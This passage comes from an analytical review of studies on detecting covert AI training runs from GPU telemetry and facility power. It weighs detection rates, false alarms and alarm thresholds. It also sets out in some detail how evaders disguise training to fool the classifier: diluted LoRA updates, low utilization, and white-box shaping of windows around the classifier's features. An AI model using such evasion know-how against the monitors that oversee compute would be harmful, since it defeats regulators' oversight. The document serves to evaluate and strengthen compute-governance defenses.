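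Rahman and Tajdari consider this failure irrelevant to governance, since a regulator can collect examples from many GPU models. That seems reasonable for chips already on sale, but the argument is weaker for new generations. When they left out one of the two A100 versions, the other stayed among the examples. The two H100 versions and the H200 also share a generation, so leaving one out still left examples from related chips. The B200 is the only data-center chip of its generation in the corpus and the only GPU that fell short of 100%. Its shortfall is tiny, so this single case is mildly encouraging for future chips.

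### Earlier and independent studies

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* asked contestants to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job was training on V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA data-center model. The labeled data contains no inference or non-AI jobs, so it can't show that AI can be distinguished from other computing. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless cite the challenge as an example of earlier work that made this distinction, and they present their baseline as confirming that work.

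The contest's sensor readings do contain enough detail to identify the network in most cases. The organizers' best classifier, a random forest, was correct 93.02% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It used only 28 numbers per recording, which measure how much each of the seven sensor readings varies and how each pair varies together. A monitor meant to detect training could therefore reduce customers' privacy by revealing something about the kind of model they are training.

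The 93.02% applies to a minute from the middle of each job. For the first minute, when many jobs are still loading data, the best result was 83.17%. An alert within 15 seconds of a job's start therefore deserves less trust than a later one.

The contest's 93% may also be too optimistic for new jobs, because recordings from the same job may have ended up in both the fitting set and the test set. Rahman and Tajdari avoid this problem by keeping runs together. The contest's 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings, one for each GPU in a job. The organizers put 80% of the recordings in the fitting set and 20% in the test set, but they do not say whether they kept each job's recordings in the same set. GPUs that share a training job often do nearly identical work at the same time, so if the organizers split up jobs, many test recordings had near copies in the fitting set.

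The verifier in *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* had only Llama training runs as examples. It gives a recording's distance from those examples rather than an accuracy, so someone still has to choose a cut-off for what counts as a match. A cut-off that excludes inference could also exclude the training of image networks. That would not matter for a rule that covers only large language models, but it would matter for detecting whether a GPU is training any kind of model.

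### Work that the corpus leaves out

None of these tests can measure accuracy on workloads that nobody recorded, such as a server answering many users at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes inference as short bursts of GPU activity, often separated by idle or quiet periods. Several of the classifier's features are meant to detect this pattern.

A busy inference server can run with few pauses. In one serving test in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, requests arrived at a steady rate and the GPUs stayed near their power limit throughout, with only a few brief dips. A classifier that uses pauses to identify inference would find few here, though the lack of a regular training rhythm might still distinguish the work from training. The corpus has no such servers, so the 3.06% false-positive rate does not cover one of the most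 common uses of data-center GPUs.

A forest can make serious errors on a workload missing from the examples it learned from, even when the hardware is the same. Kimpson also tested a forest whose examples came from the same GPU and current probe as the test but did not include the prefill workload being tested. Like one of the published forests, it labeled every window of that prefill as training, but here a difference in hardware can't explain the error.

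Large clusters are also untested, since every run used a single server. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the GPUs exchange so much data. That seems plausible, particularly where the traffic leaves each GPU over PCIe, which the monitor measures.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Its method looks for the rhythm of training steps in the power draw of an entire facility. It detects at least 96% of undisguised runs in which all GPUs take each step together, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method needs at least two readings a second, twice as many as the telemetry monitor takes, and it uses the facility's total power rather than readings from each chip. The result therefore supports the idea that large runs keep a recognizable rhythm, but it does not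 establish any particular accuracy for the nine readings.

The corpus also covers only NVIDIA GPUs. Monitoring chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon would require whatever telemetry each maker provides and a new set of recorded jobs. A classifier can do badly even when it moves from one NVIDIA card to another, so it can't be expected to work on another company's chips without new examples.

The corpus has no category for reinforcement learning. This may be its most serious omission, because developers now use reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on about 10,500 GPUs, during which the model generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

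Much of the work in a reinforcement-learning run is generating the model's answers, which counts as inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) found that generation took 49% of the time in each training step for one workload and 58% for another with longer answers. It also cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. Where the same GPUs alternate between generating answers and updating the model, a monitor would correctly label many windows within a training run as inference.

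Other developers use separate GPUs for generating answers and updating the model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes generating answers on standard inference servers with an added function for loading new weights. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a run of about five days and 61,440 GPU-hours on 512 GPUs, half for updating the model and half for generating. A monitor that labeled every chip correctly would count only about 30,720 of those hours as training, so a regulator applying a compute threshold would miss half the run's compute.

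The generating GPUs might still be identifiable when they receive new weights. The servers in Senghaas and colleagues' system briefly stop generating for each update, which could cause a dip in power. But *Qwen-CUA* makes 1,000 updates in five days, or about one every seven minutes, so most 30-second windows would contain no such pause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart by their signatures as the two converge.

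## How accuracy falls when training is disguised

A reinforcement-learning run can look like inference without anyone intending it, and a developer who wants to hide training can create that resemblance on purpose. Rahman and Tajdari devoted much of their study to testing how often this works. They altered training programs so that the readings would mislead the current classifier. They then added recordings of these disguised workloads to the labeled examples and retrained the classifier to produce what they call a hardened classifier.

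After five rounds they had 51 variants in 20 strategy families, each a group of disguises that work in the same general way. Most families have only one or two variants, and the largest has 11.

### The five rounds

The first round had three families, which changed how busy the GPU appeared and when. The second added six, including training that used less memory, ran at lower clock speeds, or produced readings like those of scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. In the third round, the evaders turned to two families of training that resemble inference. One is diluted training, which mixes a little training into a larger amount of inference.

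Three of the fourth round's seven families combined or extended earlier ideas on a single GPU, and the other four spread the activity over several GPUs so that each chip's readings would look less like training. The fifth round's two families came from a white-box evader, who used knowledge of the classifier's inner workings to shape training so that individual windows would look like permitted work.

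### How much depends on the examples

A classifier fitted only to ordinary workloads detected anywhere from 0 to 100% of the disguised training, depending on the family. It missed all of the training that used feedback to control utilization. In seven of the 18 families from the first four rounds, it caught less than 40%. (Rahman and Tajdari didn't run this test for the white-box families, but guess that detection would have been 0 to 20%.)

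Some later disguises were easier for this classifier to detect. It caught 18% of the training runs that kept memory use very low, but 100% of those in a later family that combined low memory use with other changes. This may be because each change to a program can leave its own traces in the telemetry. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways, such as the GPU they used.

Once the classifier's examples included a given disguise, detection rose to 100% in every family. This is hard to reconcile with the whole-corpus test, where the classifier missed 1.1% of training windows even though most disguises were also familiar. The difference is small, though. Disguised runs make up nearly half of the training runs, so if they are about as long as the others, the classifier caught about 98% of their windows even if every window it missed came from a disguised run.

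A regulator can't record a disguise that nobody on its side has thought of. Rahman and Tajdari imitated this situation with a leave-one-strategy-out test. For each of the 20 families of disguises, they fitted the classifier to ordinary workloads and the other 19 families, then tested it on the family they had left out.

Every workload tested this way is training, so the score is only a detection rate, and a monitor that labeled everything as training would get 100%. The scores therefore mean little without a false-positive rate, which Rahman and Tajdari give only for the whole corpus, not for each of these 20 classifiers.

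### Detection of unfamiliar disguises

Rahman and Tajdari describe six classes of disguise and label two families that fit none of them as composites. The averages in this table weight every family equally.

| Class | What changes in the readings | Families | Average detection rate | Lowest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization manipulation | How busy the GPU looks, and how regularly | 6 | 88.6% | 59.1% |
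| Memory reduction | How much memory the job takes up | 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Workload mimicry | The overall pattern, which resembles other kinds of work | 2 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Training as inference | How often, and how clearly, signs of training appear | 3 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| Composites | Several of the above together | 2 | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Multi-GPU | The division of activity among GPUs | 4 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
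| White-box | The features on which the classifier relies | 2 | 65.0% | 42.6% |

In 14 of the 20 families, the classifier caught at least 97.6% of the training, and in one more it caught 93.9%. The other five were below 90%:

| Family | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| White-box LoRA | 42.6% |
| Low utilization | 59.1% |
| Feedback-controlled utilization | 80.4% |
| Diluted training | 87.3% |
| White-box full fine-tuning | 87.4% |

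The result for low utilization is worrying because this disguise is simple and requires no knowledge of the classifier. However, the final classifier might do better than 59.1%. Rahman and Tajdari say in their account of the method that the examples include every other family, but in their notes on the results for each family, they say the examples include only families from the same round and earlier ones. If the second description is right, the classifier tested on low utilization, a first-round disguise, had examples of only two other disguises.

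The multi-GPU disguises did worst at evading detection. Rahman and Tajdari explain that GPUs sharing a training run exchange data in a distinctive way, which gives the evader one more thing to hide. The monitor has no NVLink reading, so it has to infer this exchange from side effects. They consider multi-GPU training the most relevant case for governance because large models need many GPUs. But the four multi-GPU families are adapted from the two third-round families, so when one is left out, the examples still include close variants of it. Their results also don't include a separate multi-GPU family for the white-box evader.

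Rahman and Tajdari compute each rate over the runs that use the disguise, but they don't say whether the rates count windows or whole runs. The rates probably count windows. Two single-variant families both have a rate of 98.2%, which requires at least 55 cases, with one miss. The corpus has 421 disguised runs for 51 variants, or about eight per variant, and with eight cases a rate could only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

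The 42.6% therefore most likely means that the monitor labels about 43% of the windows as training, not that 57% of such runs go entirely undetected. The rates are also less certain than the number of windows suggests, because consecutive windows overlap and the labels for windows from the same run tend to be right or wrong together. Fifty-five windows might come from only three or four runs.

### Surprise from a new class

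Removing one family of disguises at a time is a fairly easy test of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar ones, since a regulator may face a disguise unrelated to any of its examples. Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier from the end of each round on most of the new disguises in the next, which is closer to what would happen if an evader thought of a new approach before the regulator did.

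| Round | Examples include no disguises | Examples include disguises up to the previous round | Leave-one-strategy-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | (same as no disguises) | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 (white-box) | not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

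Two rounds of hardening did not help the classifier detect the disguises in the third round. After learning from nine families of disguise, it caught 48 to 57% of the new disguised workloads, slightly fewer than the classifier that had learned from none. Learning to recognize training with unusual power or memory readings apparently doesn't help much in detecting training that resembles inference.

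Detection of the third-round disguises then rose to between 87% and 100%, even with the tested family left out of the examples. By then, the examples included the other third-round family, and the defenders had added features with these disguises in mind.

The multi-GPU disguises show the same effect. The lowest detection rate rose from 71% to 99.6% after the defenders obtained examples of this class. Rahman and Tajdari call these disguises "unforeseen" in their conclusion, which is fair only in the sense that the classifier had no examples of the particular family. It did have examples of the same general approach. The defenders also added multi-GPU recordings at this stage, and those alone could have helped.

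The lowest score in the last column rises from 59% in the first round to 98% or more in the fourth. Hardening may gradually make the classifier robust to anything new, or the evaders may have been running out of new ideas, making each disguise more like earlier ones. The drop to 43% in the fifth round doesn't show which explanation is right, because by then the evaders also knew how the classifier worked.

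### The average and the minimum

The 18 leave-one-strategy-out rates from the first four rounds average 95.2%. Including the two white-box rates, 87.4% and 42.6%, lowers the average over all 20 families to 92.2%. Rahman and Tajdari also report that an average of 6.2% of the training evaded detection in the 14 single-GPU families without white-box knowledge, or a detection rate of 93.8%.

An average of this kind describes an evader who chooses a family at random. If an evader uses family *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the monitor detects that family at rate *d*ᵢ, the expected detection rate is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ over all the families. Setting every probability to 1/20 gives 92.2%. But an evader who knows the rates and wants only to avoid detection will always use the family with the lowest rate, which reduces the expected detection rate to 42.6%.

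| Families available to the evader | Missed if the evader picks at random | Missed if the evader picks the best disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 18 families without white-box knowledge | 4.8% | 40.9% |
| All 20 families | 7.8% | 57.4% |

Informed choice therefore increases the share of missed training more than sevenfold, or more than eightfold without the white-box families.

The average also depends on how the disguises are divided into families. Counting the four multi-GPU families as one would lower it from 92.2% to 90.8%. Adding ten new disguises that the monitor always caught would raise it to 94.8%. Neither change would affect the monitor's accuracy on white-box LoRA. The minimum avoids this problem because testing more disguises on the same classifier can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

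Real evaders may be caught more often than the minimum suggests. The classifier detected nine of the 20 families every time, so an evader who guessed could easily pick one of those. Some disguises also slow training so much that an evader might accept a higher risk of detection to finish sooner. But a regulator can't count on evaders guessing badly, particularly when the detection rates are public.

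The 42.6% detection rate is an average over three variants of white-box LoRA, so at least one variant had a rate that low or lower. Rates can differ greatly within a family. In the family with 11 variants, the classifier trained without disguised examples caught 19% of one variant and 100% of another.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises on their simulated facility-level detector, assuming an operator who knows how it works. Only one disguise defeated the detector, but in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. They highlight this disguise, which suits the problem better than reporting an average over all eight, because an average would have obscured the failure.

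The leave-one-strategy-out average is 92.2%, not the 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp give, which is the whole-corpus accuracy. Their mistake makes the error rate look less than a quarter of its real size. Rahman and Tajdari may have contributed to the confusion, because they mention "98.2% accuracy with leave-one-out adversarial robustness" when discussing hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp quote the lowest rate, 42.6%, correctly.

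### Why small, diluted updates leave little trace

In white-box LoRA, the optimizer update is short because LoRA trains so few weights, and dilution surrounds the training with genuine inference. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the low detection rate to this combination, which leaves a signal barely stronger than the ordinary variation in the readings.

The classifier's features summarize a whole window, so a brief event has little effect on most of them. Suppose an inference job's power draw varies irregularly around 600 watts with a standard deviation of 100 watts, and an optimizer update lowers one of the 30 readings in a window to 400 watts. The table compares this with six such drops.

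| Readings at 400 W | Mean of the window | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 W | 100 W |
| One | 593 W | 105 W |
| Six | 560 W | 120 W |

A single drop changes both numbers so little that normal differences between inference jobs would hide it. The drop also wouldn't stand out, since a job this variable will sometimes reach 400 watts anyway. Six drops shift the numbers more, and if they come at regular intervals, autocorrelation can detect the repetition. An update that lasts well under a second may not appear in the readings at all, because the monitor takes only one per second.

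Gargiulo and Kulp give much the same explanation for their own classifier's trouble with diluted LoRA, although it uses a current probe that samples millions of times a second. The probe is fast enough to capture the update, but averaging features over the whole recording still obscures it, so they added a separate rule to detect the update itself.

Dilution also weakens the argument that the energy of the backward pass must give training away. If a share *s* of the tokens goes to training and the rest to inference, the rule-of-thumb costs for a model with N weights (2N operations per token for inference, 6N for full training and 4N for LoRA) average out to:

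- 2N × (1 + 2*s*) for full training
- 2N × (1 + *s*) for LoRA

When a quarter of the tokens go to training, the workload does 50% more arithmetic than pure inference if it uses full training, and 25% more if it uses LoRA. This excess shrinks in proportion to the share of tokens used for training. It never reaches zero while training continues, but a monitor that can't count tokens has to distinguish it from all the other reasons one inference job uses more energy than another. An evader who lowers the share to hide the training also gets less training done in the same time.

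### What the defenders added

The defenders responded to most disguises by adding recordings of them to the classifier's training examples. After the third and fifth rounds, they also gave the classifier new features.

| Added after | Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | Power–memory correlation | Whether power draw and memory use rise and fall together |
| Round 3 | Cumulative energy | The total energy used over a stretch of readings |
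| Round 5 | Early memory growth | How much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds |
| Round 5 | Time to memory plateau | How long memory use takes to level off |

Rahman and Tajdari call some of their features physics-based, meaning that they follow from something training can't avoid, most clearly using energy. The defenders added the more specific memory features because one disguise had concealed the growth in memory use that normally marks the start of training. These features are most useful near the start of a job, since memory use often stays flat afterward.

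These features seem less suited to detecting diluted LoRA, because LoRA needs little extra memory and the energy signal weakens as the share of training falls. The defenders changed the features and the examples together, so it's impossible to tell how much each feature helped.

The fifth round also added more recordings of ordinary inference on data-center GPUs, using language models similar in size to those in the disguised training runs. This makes sense because most of a GPU's work during diluted training is inference. A classifier trained on few examples of ordinary inference from models of that size could mistake the model's size for a sign of hidden training. It would then detect the disguise reliably in tests but raise false alarms about honest customers.

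### How demanding the contest was

The same team built the classifier and tried to evade it. This made the test harder, because the evaders knew the classifier's weaknesses from the beginning and designed each new disguise around them, while an outsider would usually know less. But it also limited the test to one team's ideas, and people who have just built a defense may not be the best at imagining how to defeat it.

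The leave-one-strategy-out test may overstate detection rates for new disguises. The defenders chose features such as the time to memory plateau after seeing what the white-box evader could do. When they later left a white-box family out of the examples, the classifier still had features designed with white-box disguises in mind. A regulator facing a new disguise would not have that advantage.

The team also has a stake in the subject. The study is one of six papers from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of these papers lists the institute's own proposed international agreement among those that would restrict training. This strengthens the case for having people with no stake in the monitor try to defeat it. It isn't a reason to distrust the measurements, and the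 team published the result that is worst for its monitor.

The 42.6% for white-box LoRA is imprecise because it averages only three variants. A fourth could have moved the average to anywhere from 32% (if the classifier missed all of it) to 57% (if it caught all of it). The 87.4% for white-box full fine-tuning is somewhat more dependable because it averages eight variants.

There was also only one white-box round. The evader studied the classifier from the fourth round, which then caught as little as 6% of the disguised training. The defenders hardened the classifier against other fifth-round disguises before measuring the 43 to 87%, so these figures describe an evader with inside knowledge of the previous version. Someone who knew the current version might do much better, but no one tested that. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that more white-box rounds are needed to learn whether the classifier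 would become generally resistant or whether an evader with inside knowledge would always evade it.

The evaders worked only in PyTorch and wrote no low-level code. A well-funded developer could hire engineers to write custom kernels, which give finer control over the chip. That might produce disguises unlike any of the 20 families, and the third round showed that hardening can carry over poorly to a new class. Rahman and Tajdari list this as a limitation and ask other researchers to attack the classifier and publish what they find.

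Later studies have not filled these gaps. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises and caution that these are not a comprehensive evaluation. Kimpson tested five, but the evader had not tuned any of them to the detector, and none was diluted LoRA. Kimpson also points out that the verifier can fit classifiers like these only to disguises it has anticipated.

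## False alarms, repeated observation and the cost of hiding

A detection rate applies to a single window, but a monitor that starts a new 30-second window every 15 seconds classifies 5,760 windows per GPU each day. At the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured across their whole corpus, the monitor would flag a GPU that never trains about 176 times a day. Across 10,000 such GPUs, it would raise about 1.76 million false flags a day.

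These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because a real data center runs a different mix of workloads from the one in the corpus, and a few customers may cause most of the false alarms.

### How many flags are correct

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as training becomes rarer. If a share *b* of all windows show training, the monitor detects training at rate *d*, and it wrongly flags other work at rate *f*, the precision is

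*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the monitor checks 100,000 windows, of which 1% show training. At the whole-corpus detection rate of 98.9%, it flags 989 of the 1,000 training windows and 3,029 of the 99,000 others, so about 25% of its flags are correct. The detection rate for white-box LoRA was 42.6% when the classifier had no examples of it. If all the training uses white-box LoRA, the monitor flags 426 training windows and the same 3,029 others, so about 12% of its flags are correct.

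| Share of windows that show training | Correct flags at 98.9% detection | Correct flags at 42.6% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 25% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% |

The last column assumes that the whole-corpus false-positive rate of 3.06% also applies to that test.

When training is rare, reducing false positives raises the share of flags that are correct far more than detecting more of the training does. With 1% training, catching every training window would raise that share only from 24.6% to 24.8%. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the measured rate.

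### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to reduce false flags is to raise the probability threshold for flagging a window. How far to raise it depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with missed training. If a window has probability *p* of being training, flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the loss from a false alarm. Ignoring it has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, where *M* is the loss from missing training. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

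A regulator and a cloud provider can use the same classifier with different thresholds, without refitting it. A regulator searching for a secret training run might consider a miss 99 times as bad as a wasted check, so it would flag any workload with more than a 1% estimated probability of being training. A cloud provider that could lose a customer over a false accusation might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 80%.

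These thresholds work only if the probabilities are right for the place being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari call their forest's probabilities calibrated, which means that about 90% of the windows with a score of 90% really are training. But that can hold only where the mix of work is similar to the mix used for calibration. Suppose half the windows used for calibration were training. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1. In a cloud where 1% of windows show training, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A provider that applied its 80% threshold to the raw score would flag this window even though it is very probably not training.

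Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, shows this with a toy example and explains that calibration doesn't account for how common each kind of case is. A monitor can instead set its threshold from recordings of permitted work. If false flags on 1% of windows are acceptable, the threshold is the score that only 1% of those recordings exceed. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold of their facility-level detector this way, using simulated recordings.

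Rahman and Tajdari give their rates at only one threshold, so it is unclear how much the detection rate would fall if a provider raised the threshold. It would probably fall most for diluted training, whose scores are likely to be closest to those of ordinary inference.

### Watching the same run for longer

Training runs last for hours or months, so a monitor has many chances to catch them, and repetition might make up for a weak detector. If every window were independent and the detector flagged each with probability *d*, the chance of at least one flag in *n* windows would be 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. At a detection rate of 42.6%, ten windows would give a 99.6% chance of catching the run.

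But the same formula applies to honest work. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a GPU doing honest work has a 27% chance of being flagged at least once in ten windows. After 100 windows, or 25 minutes, the chance is above 95%, so if one flag were enough for an accusation, almost everyone would soon be accused.

Counting flags over a day makes better use of repeated observation. The disguised run would produce about 2,450 flags and the honest GPU about 176. If the windows were independent, the honest GPU's count would have a standard deviation of 13, so a limit of 300 flags a day would separate the two almost perfectly.

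But windows from one run are not independent. Neighboring windows overlap, and even windows hours apart usually come from the same program doing the same thing. In the extreme case, a disguise might work in every window of some runs and in no window of the others. A detection rate of 42.6% would then mean that the monitor detects 42.6% of the runs, however long it observes them.

| After ten windows | If windows are independent | If all windows of a run get the same label |
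|---|---|---|
| Disguised runs with at least one flag | 99.6% | 42.6% |
| Honest runs with at least one flag | 26.7% | 3.1% |

Real runs fall in between. A standard formula estimates how many independent windows would give as precise an average as *n* correlated ones: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between two windows from the same run. If *ρ* were 0.1, a day's 5,760 windows would give about the same precision as ten independent ones. Rahman and Tajdari don't report this correlation.

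A simulation by Kimpson and colleagues shows how repeated observation can succeed or fail. They simulated 200 day-long runs of each of two versions of the one disguise that defeats their detector, and judged every run in five-minute windows. Their test compares each window's score with those of 5,000 windows of honest work. If a fraction *p* of the honest windows score at least as high, the window is assigned a factor of 1 / (2√*p*). This factor is 5 when *p* = 0.01, 1 when *p* = 0.25 and 0.5 when *p* = 1. The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

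The factors average about 1 for honest work, so if the honest windows are independent, the product has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the monitor runs. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms. A real facility could produce more, because whatever makes one honest window look suspicious may last for weeks.

Against one version of the disguise, the detector flagged as few as 8% of a run's windows, compared with 1% of windows from honest work. The test still caught 68% of these runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. A weak detector can therefore be enough if it flags training clearly more often than honest work.

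The other version was harder to catch. The test flagged 44% of its runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. For 25 of the runs it missed, the product wasn't growing on average, so the test wouldn't have caught them however long it continued. The detector flagged some runs at close to the rate for honest work, so observing them repeatedly didn't help.

The 42.6% figure is consistent with both possibilities, and three variants are too few to tell which is right. If the telemetry monitor flagged roughly 43% of the windows in every white-box LoRA run, a few hours of monitoring would probably be enough to detect each run, because that rate is about 14 times the false-positive rate. If it flagged most windows in some runs and only 3% in others, the second group could continue undetected indefinitely.

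### Alarms that need several flags

A simpler approach is to ignore isolated flags. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows and ends it after five unflagged windows in a row. The next table applies the three-of-five rule to Rahman and Tajdari's rates, again assuming independent windows.

| Work | Chance of flagging one window | Chance of flagging at least three of five |
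|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.06% | 0.03% |
| White-box LoRA | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| Training, whole-corpus rate | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

The rule lowers the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold and reduces detection only slightly. Over ten separate groups of five windows, which take about 12 minutes, the disguised run would have a 99% chance of causing an alarm and the honest GPU a 0.3% chance. Still, an honest GPU would cause a false alarm about every three days, and 10,000 honest GPUs would cause about 3,000 a day.

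The real number could be much higher, because false flags tend to cluster. A workload that resembles training in one window will often resemble it in the next. A three-of-five rule filters out random errors, but it would still flag a customer whose ordinary work looks like training all day. A stricter rule could also miss short bursts of training, although Kimpson's monitor caught every hidden episode in its continuous test under rules ranging from two flags in three windows to five in five.

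At these rates, an alarm can only justify looking further. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate without showing that anyone broke the agreement. The operator may have made a mistake or may have a legitimate explanation. The false-alarm rate determines how many inspectors the system needs.

A large run also gives the monitor many chips to observe. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses this advantage in a different scheme, where inspectors search a sample of chips for saved snapshots of a model in training. For example, if 10,000 out of a million chips take part in a run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A small sample is enough because finding a snapshot is strong evidence. A telemetry flag is much weaker evidence, and combining flags from many chips helps less than it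 seems to, because chips in the same run do similar work and a disguise that fools the monitor on one chip may well fool it on the others.

### What the energy argument leaves open

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to hide other signs of training. But training uses three times as much energy as inference only when both process the same number of tokens, and the monitor can't count tokens.

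Suppose a day's energy use matches inference on 300 million tokens. By the three-to-one rule, it also matches training on 100 million tokens, or inference on 150 million and training on 50 million, so the monitor can't determine from the energy total alone how much of each took place.

A trusted token count would help, but the monitor would also need the energy used per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100. The energy depends mostly on the number format, and also on the values being multiplied. The same power trace can therefore come from fewer high-energy operations or more low-energy ones.

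Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two. That variation could mask the 50% extra arithmetic in a job that uses a quarter of its tokens for full training.

The paper uses these measurements to calculate how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, assuming that the declared work really ran. The worst-case bound is 116% of the chip's capacity over the period. It can exceed 100% because the paper measures capacity in the declared number format, and the hidden work could use a faster one. The bound may not be reachable in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and certain other restrictions apply.

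These results cover only total energy, while the telemetry monitor also uses memory readings and the rhythm of the power trace. Still, they show that energy is a weaker safeguard than the three-to-one ratio suggests. An evader who hides training still has to do the extra computation of the backward pass, which could deter some evaders even if the monitor often misses them.

### How much a disguise slows training

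Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much disguises slow training on a single H200. They disguised the training of four language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and compared the throughput, in real training tokens per second, with that of ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. If a disguise reduces throughput by a share *q*, the run takes 1 / (1 − *q*) times as long, so a 50% loss doubles the time.

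| Kind of disguise | Throughput lost | Length of the run compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Less distinct optimizer updates | 28.1–55.8% | 1.4–2.3 times |
| Reduced activity | 39.1–41.7% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Dilution | 48.1–56.2% | 1.9–2.3 times |
| Diluted LoRA | 33.8–69.3% | 1.5–3.3 times |

The figures for diluted LoRA understate the slowdown for someone who planned to use LoRA anyway, because ordinary LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb, it needs about two-thirds as much arithmetic. Diluted LoRA could therefore take nearly five times as long as undisguised LoRA.

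The loss from dilution depends on whether the added inference has any value. Gargiulo and Kulp treat it as a decoy, so they count all the time spent on it as lost. A company with customers has to run inference anyway, and mixing it with training might delay the training without wasting much computing power.

A disguise can also reduce the quality of the finished model, which throughput doesn't measure. The disguise that defeated Kimpson and colleagues' facility-level detector hardly slowed training, but it made each token less useful. In tests with a small language model, one version needed 267% more compute to reach the same quality, and the other needed 93% more. The version that needed 93% more was also the one that could escape detection for a whole day, so using more compute doesn't necessarily make a disguise harder to detect.

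### A very large run and a small fine-tune

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that overhead makes hiding training "unviable at frontier scale", meaning for the largest training runs. They don't report how much their own disguises slow training, and they leave the performance loss from white-box disguises to future work. Gargiulo and Kulp's penalties give a rough way to test the claim.

The example below assumes that H100s sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second (40% of peak) and cost $2 per GPU-hour, with a slowdown of 1.4 to 3.3 times at every scale.

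| Training job | GPU-hours, undisguised | GPU-hours, disguised | Cost, undisguised | Cost, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, the old US reporting threshold | 69 million | 97–226 million | $139 million | $193–452 million |
| 10^23 operations, the limit for fine-tuning in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 69,000 | 97,000–226,000 | $139,000 | $193,000–452,000 |
| Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens | 33 | 46–109 | $67 | $93–217 |

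On 10,000 GPUs, the largest run would take 13 to 31 months instead of 9.5. A company racing its competitors might find that delay worse than the added expense, since its model could be out of date before training finished.

The added cost may not make hiding impossible. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that a developer could spend up to two years on a run. Even with the largest slowdown, about 13,000 GPUs could complete the run in that time. Rahman also estimates that spreading a run of 10^25 operations over many small sites would cost about three times as much as running it in one place, and does not consider this a substantial barrier. If disguising the workload also tripled the cost, that should be no more of a barrier to a developer with enough money.

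The penalties are also least reliable for a run of this size. Gargiulo and Kulp measured them on one GPU, while a large run has thousands that wait for each other at every step, so a delay on one chip could hold up all the rest and make the slowdown worse. But they tested only four disguises, and a well-funded developer might find others that slow training less. Their disguises were also meant to fool a current probe, so the same slowdown might hide a run better or worse from a telemetry monitor.

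The single-GPU measurements are more relevant to the small fine-tune, which can run on one chip or a few. Hiding it adds at most $150 to its cost and, on eight GPUs, lengthens it from four hours to about 14. Few people with a reason to hide such a job would be deterred by that. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor is also weakest on small jobs, since all five families with detection rates below 90% were single-GPU or white-box disguises.

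A forum post titled *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* argues that the performance penalties of hiding training can deter people with economic motives but not those preparing for catastrophic misuse, because "they can pay and they can wait". It suggests that only measures such as chip registries, location checks and remote shutdown might work against the second group.

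## Whether the readings themselves can be trusted

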